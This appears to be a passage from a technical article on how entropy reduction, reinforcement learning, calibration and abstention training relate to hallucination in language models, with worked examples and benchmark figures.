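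Agarwal and colleagues also lowered entropy while a model was answering, by adjusting the logits at each token without changing the weights. In their best-known result, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 10.7% of the full problems in SciCode, a scientific programming test, while GPT-4o solved 9.2%. That is seven of the 65 problems against six. The adjustment never changes which token ranks first, so it can only move sampling closer to greedy decoding at each step.

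Grouping answers by meaning before lowering the entropy also works. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* reports that minimizing semantic entropy raised Qwen2.5-7B from 32.1% to 50.1% on MMLU-Pro, an exam that tests knowledge as well as reasoning. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring factual accuracy. But training started from a base model, which may have already learned many of the answers and failed to present them properly, and a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure how often a model invents details in free text.

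### Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often lowers entropy even when the training objective has no entropy term, because rewarding successful answers makes them more likely and the alternatives less so. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps, equivalent to going from 1.21 to 1.07 choices per token. The agent stopped exploring, so it could no longer discover better strategies, a failure researchers call entropy collapse.

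*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces entropy collapse mainly to tokens with a positive advantage, meaning tokens in answers that score above their group's average. It also finds that training choices, including the diversity of the data, affect entropy. Models with more severe collapse were more miscalibrated.

Lower entropy nevertheless tends to accompany better performance while training lasts. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to such runs in 2025:

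R = −a · exp(H) + b

R is the model's performance, H is its average token entropy, and a and b are constants from the fit. Since exp(H) is the effective number of choices per token, the formula means that performance rises linearly as the number of choices falls towards one. Performance reaches its maximum, b − a, at zero entropy. If a were 0.2 and b were 0.8, for example, a model with no entropy left would still fail 40% of the time. The formula describes how performance and entropy change together as a checker rewards correct answers, so it doesn't predict the effect of reducing entropy by other means.

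Developers therefore often try to keep entropy from falling too far. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) explains that too much entropy is also harmful, because random variation then obscures the learning signal.

Collapse onto a wrong answer is particularly hard to reverse. In GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and each answer's advantage is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

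If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 point each, they get an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the group provides no training signal. *DEEPO* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, identifies these unanimously wrong groups as one reason that hallucinations persist.

In the two-answer example, a model with a 40% chance of giving the right answer will produce it at least once in eight tries about 98% of the time. If an entropy penalty cuts that chance to 18%, the figure falls to about 80%, and at 2% it falls to 15%. A penalty that makes a wrong answer more certain can therefore make that answer harder for later training to correct.

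### Does reinforcement learning increase hallucination?

Li and Ng (2025) argue nearly the opposite in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, that reinforcement learning causes hallucination partly by keeping entropy high. They call this cause "entropy-induced randomness". Under their theorem, a model must keep its entropy above a positive minimum to discover correct answers.

The proof assumes that every answer the model hasn't explored keeps a probability of at least ε. This minimum would guarantee positive entropy, but the reward doesn't impose it. Expected reward is highest when the model always answers correctly, which it can do with zero entropy. The runs in which entropy collapsed also show that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't enforce the minimum.

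Another of their theorems fits the evidence better. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, it never receives a reward, and its expected learning signal is zero. With finite logits the signal is never exactly zero, but it can be tiny. In the two-answer case, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the logit gap is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right answer. When p is 0.1%, the slope is about 0.001. This explains how low entropy can cause a falsehood to persist.

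Li and Ng also compared models on three hallucination tests. HaluEval asks which of two answers is factual, and TruthfulQA and HalluQA ask for free answers that another model judges. These are four of their results, as percentages of truthful or correct answers:

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (trained to reason) | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
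| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| o1 (trained to reason) | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |

DeepSeek's reasoning model did worse than its counterpart on every test, but OpenAI's did better. Some smaller reasoning models scored implausibly low. One got 11.6% on HaluEval, where random guessing would get 50%, so its answers may have been in a format the grading couldn't handle.

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning generally reduces hallucination when supervised fine-tuning comes first, but a survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), treats the question as unsettled. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of entropy, because the models also differ in many other ways.

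The direction of the entropy change doesn't predict calibration either. In *Thinking, Faithful and Stable* (2025), reward-guided training lowered average entropy slightly, from 0.431 to 0.405, and calibration improved. In the experiments described above, severe entropy collapse came with worse calibration. Calibration probably depends more on what the reward encourages than on how far entropy falls.

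### Narrower and less calibrated models

As Yang and colleagues showed with branching factors, alignment tuning also narrows a model's output, which can make its confidence less informative. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the pretrained model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the two-answer example shows how this can happen. With λ = 1, the model assigns 82% probability to its favored answer, which is still right only 60% of the time. Its greedy answers are no more accurate than before, but it is now overconfident in them.

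### Matching the entropy of human text

Cao and colleagues study whether a model's output has the right amount of randomness overall. They call a model entropy calibrated if the entropy of its output equals its log loss on human text.

This kind of calibration doesn't guarantee true answers. If the four probabilities in the composer example are accurate over many composers, the model's expected log loss equals its entropy, 0.85 nats, but 46% of the birth years it samples are false.

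Base models usually have too much entropy, and the excess grows as they write, because log loss per token doesn't share the rise in entropy described in the first section. It stays level or falls slightly with length. Cao and colleagues cite a bound by Braverman and colleagues (2020) on how far apart the two can get. If the KL divergence between the human distribution and the model's is ε, the gap at step t is at most

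ε + √(εt)

With ε = 0.01, that allows a gap of 0.11 nats at the first token and 3.2 nats at the thousandth. These are upper limits, so a model may drift less, but they show that a small initial error doesn't rule out a large one later.

To estimate how much larger models would help, Cao and colleagues analyze a simplified model that goes off the rails whenever it produces a token it saw only once in training. If the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of drawing such a token from m training tokens shrinks as

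m^(1/α − 1)

This is the same share of once-seen items that Kalai and Vempala used to bound false statements, applied here to tokens instead of facts. For computer code, where α is about 1.5, the exponent is −0.33, so a thousand times more data would cut the problem tenfold. For stories, where α is about 1.1, the exponent is −0.10, and the same reduction would take ten billion times more data.

They then measured four families of models with up to 72 billion parameters. The gap between entropy and log loss did shrink faster with model size for code, with exponents of around −0.2 for older families and −0.35 for newer ones. For stories and Wikipedia text, the exponents were around 0 and −0.13. Three datasets are too few to establish the theory, but they suggest that size alone won't fix the drift in prose soon.

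Lower temperatures and instruction tuning both reduce entropy, but they raise log loss, as the entropy penalty did in the two-answer table. A higher log loss means that, on average, the model gives lower probability to what people write. In the largest instruction-tuned models, entropy fell too far, to below their log loss.

Braverman and colleagues showed that this drawback is avoidable in principle, by applying temperature to whole answers instead of to each token. In the earlier example, the probabilities were 40% for 1912, 35% for 1921 and 25% for 1924. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole answers changes them to 46%, 36% and 18%, so 1912 stays the most likely. Applying it token by token, with the first three digits as one token, gives 31%, 46% and 23%, so 1921 becomes the most likely. But the whole-answer method requires adding up the probabilities of every possible answer, which is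 impossible for long texts.

Cao and colleagues prove that a shortcut exists under one main assumption. A learning algorithm must be able to predict the future entropy of a text, meaning the total entropy of the rest of the answer, with a small average error δ on new examples. The method then changes the probability of each candidate token to

p̃ ∝ exp((1 + αₜ) · log p̂ − αₜ · F)

where p̂ is the original probability, F is the predicted future entropy if the model picks that token, and αₜ is a weight for step t. The weights minimize log loss on human text, one step at a time from the last token back to the first. For an answer of T tokens, the final gap between entropy and log loss is at most about 2Tδ in total, plus a small term for imperfect optimization, and the log loss is no higher than before.

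The procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every step and every candidate token. With 1,000 steps and 100,000 tokens, it would need 100 million predictors. The EPIC method in the previous section uses a short lookahead instead. Neither method includes a term for whether the output is true.

### A proved trade-off between hallucination and breadth

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas proved in 2025 that a language model can sometimes avoid falsehoods only by producing a narrower range of statements. In their setting, the model is given an endless series of valid statements, but not the rule that makes them valid. After some point, it must produce only valid statements. To have breadth, it must also be able to produce every valid statement it hasn't yet been given. For most collections of possible rules, a broad class of models that includes next-token predictors can't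 do both.

Suppose the valid statements are either all the whole numbers or all except one forbidden number, and the examples can arrive in any order. A model that always names a number larger than any before will eventually pass the forbidden number and make no more errors, but it will never produce many of the smaller valid numbers. To have breadth, it must sometimes produce 17 even if 17 hasn't appeared in the examples, and no finite set of valid examples can show whether 17 is missing by chance or because it is forbidden.

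Kleinberg and Mullainathan had shown earlier that a model can always avoid errors in this setting if breadth isn't required. Kalavasis and colleagues also show that a model can both avoid errors and keep breadth if its training includes examples of *invalid* statements, for example by labelling 17 as forbidden. Feedback after pretraining can supply this kind of information, but an entropy penalty can't, because it doesn't identify any statement as false.

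A narrow model can still be untruthful under the theorem, as when it always names Sydney as the capital of Australia.

### Training for support or abstention

More promising methods change which answers training favors. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) trains models to reuse words from a supplied document. It attributes the benefit partly to lower entropy, arguing that concentrating probability on the document's tokens necessarily reduces entropy. But doing so can also raise entropy. If a model gives 90% to an unsupported word and 5% to each of two words in the document, its entropy is 0.39 nats. Splitting all the probability equally between the two document words removes the unsupported word but raises the entropy to 0.69 nats.

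Li and Ng changed the reward directly. Their method splits the model's reasoning into sentences and has another model compare each one with evidence from Wikipedia. A supported sentence scores 1, a contradicted one −1, and a neutral one 0. After training, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's TruthfulQA answers that were truthful rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and its accuracy on HaluEval from 48.0% to 83.0%. The trained model also did better on HaluEval than a version trained on the same data with rewards only for correct final answers, which is good evidence that checking the intermediate claims helped.

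The facts used in fine-tuning also affect how much a model fabricates. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, report that teaching a model new facts can damage what it learned in pretraining. They reduce this damage by penalizing changes in the model's output distribution. Unlike an entropy penalty, this penalty is meant to preserve the model's existing answers, whether they are confident or not. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) finds that fine-tuning on text the model wrote and judged factual often improves accuracy more than fine-tuning on verified facts.

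A model can also learn to say "I don't know", which lowers entropy as effectively as choosing an answer does but has very different results. In the table below, the probability of 1912 rises to 97% in the second row, and "I don't know" gets 97% in the third. In both rows, the other responses share the remaining 3% in their original proportions.

| Model | Entropy (nats) | False answers if 1912 is right | If 1921 is right | If 1908 is right |
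|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.85 | 30% | 80% | 100% |
| Trained to favor 1912 | 0.16 | 3% | 98% | 100% |
| Trained to abstain | 0.16 | 0.9% | 2.4% | 3% |

The two trained models have almost the same entropy, but when the year is really 1921, one gives false answers about 40 times as often as the other. The drawback of abstaining is that when 1912 is right, the abstaining model gives that answer only 2% of the time, compared with 70% for the original model.

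Abstention therefore helps only if training limits it to questions the model is likely to get wrong and the grading doesn't reward guessing. Developers could identify those questions by how much the model's answers vary. If entropy minimization has already raised the probability of 1912 to 97%, the answers will hardly vary, so developers would have to identify the questions before lowering the entropy or find another sign of uncertainty.
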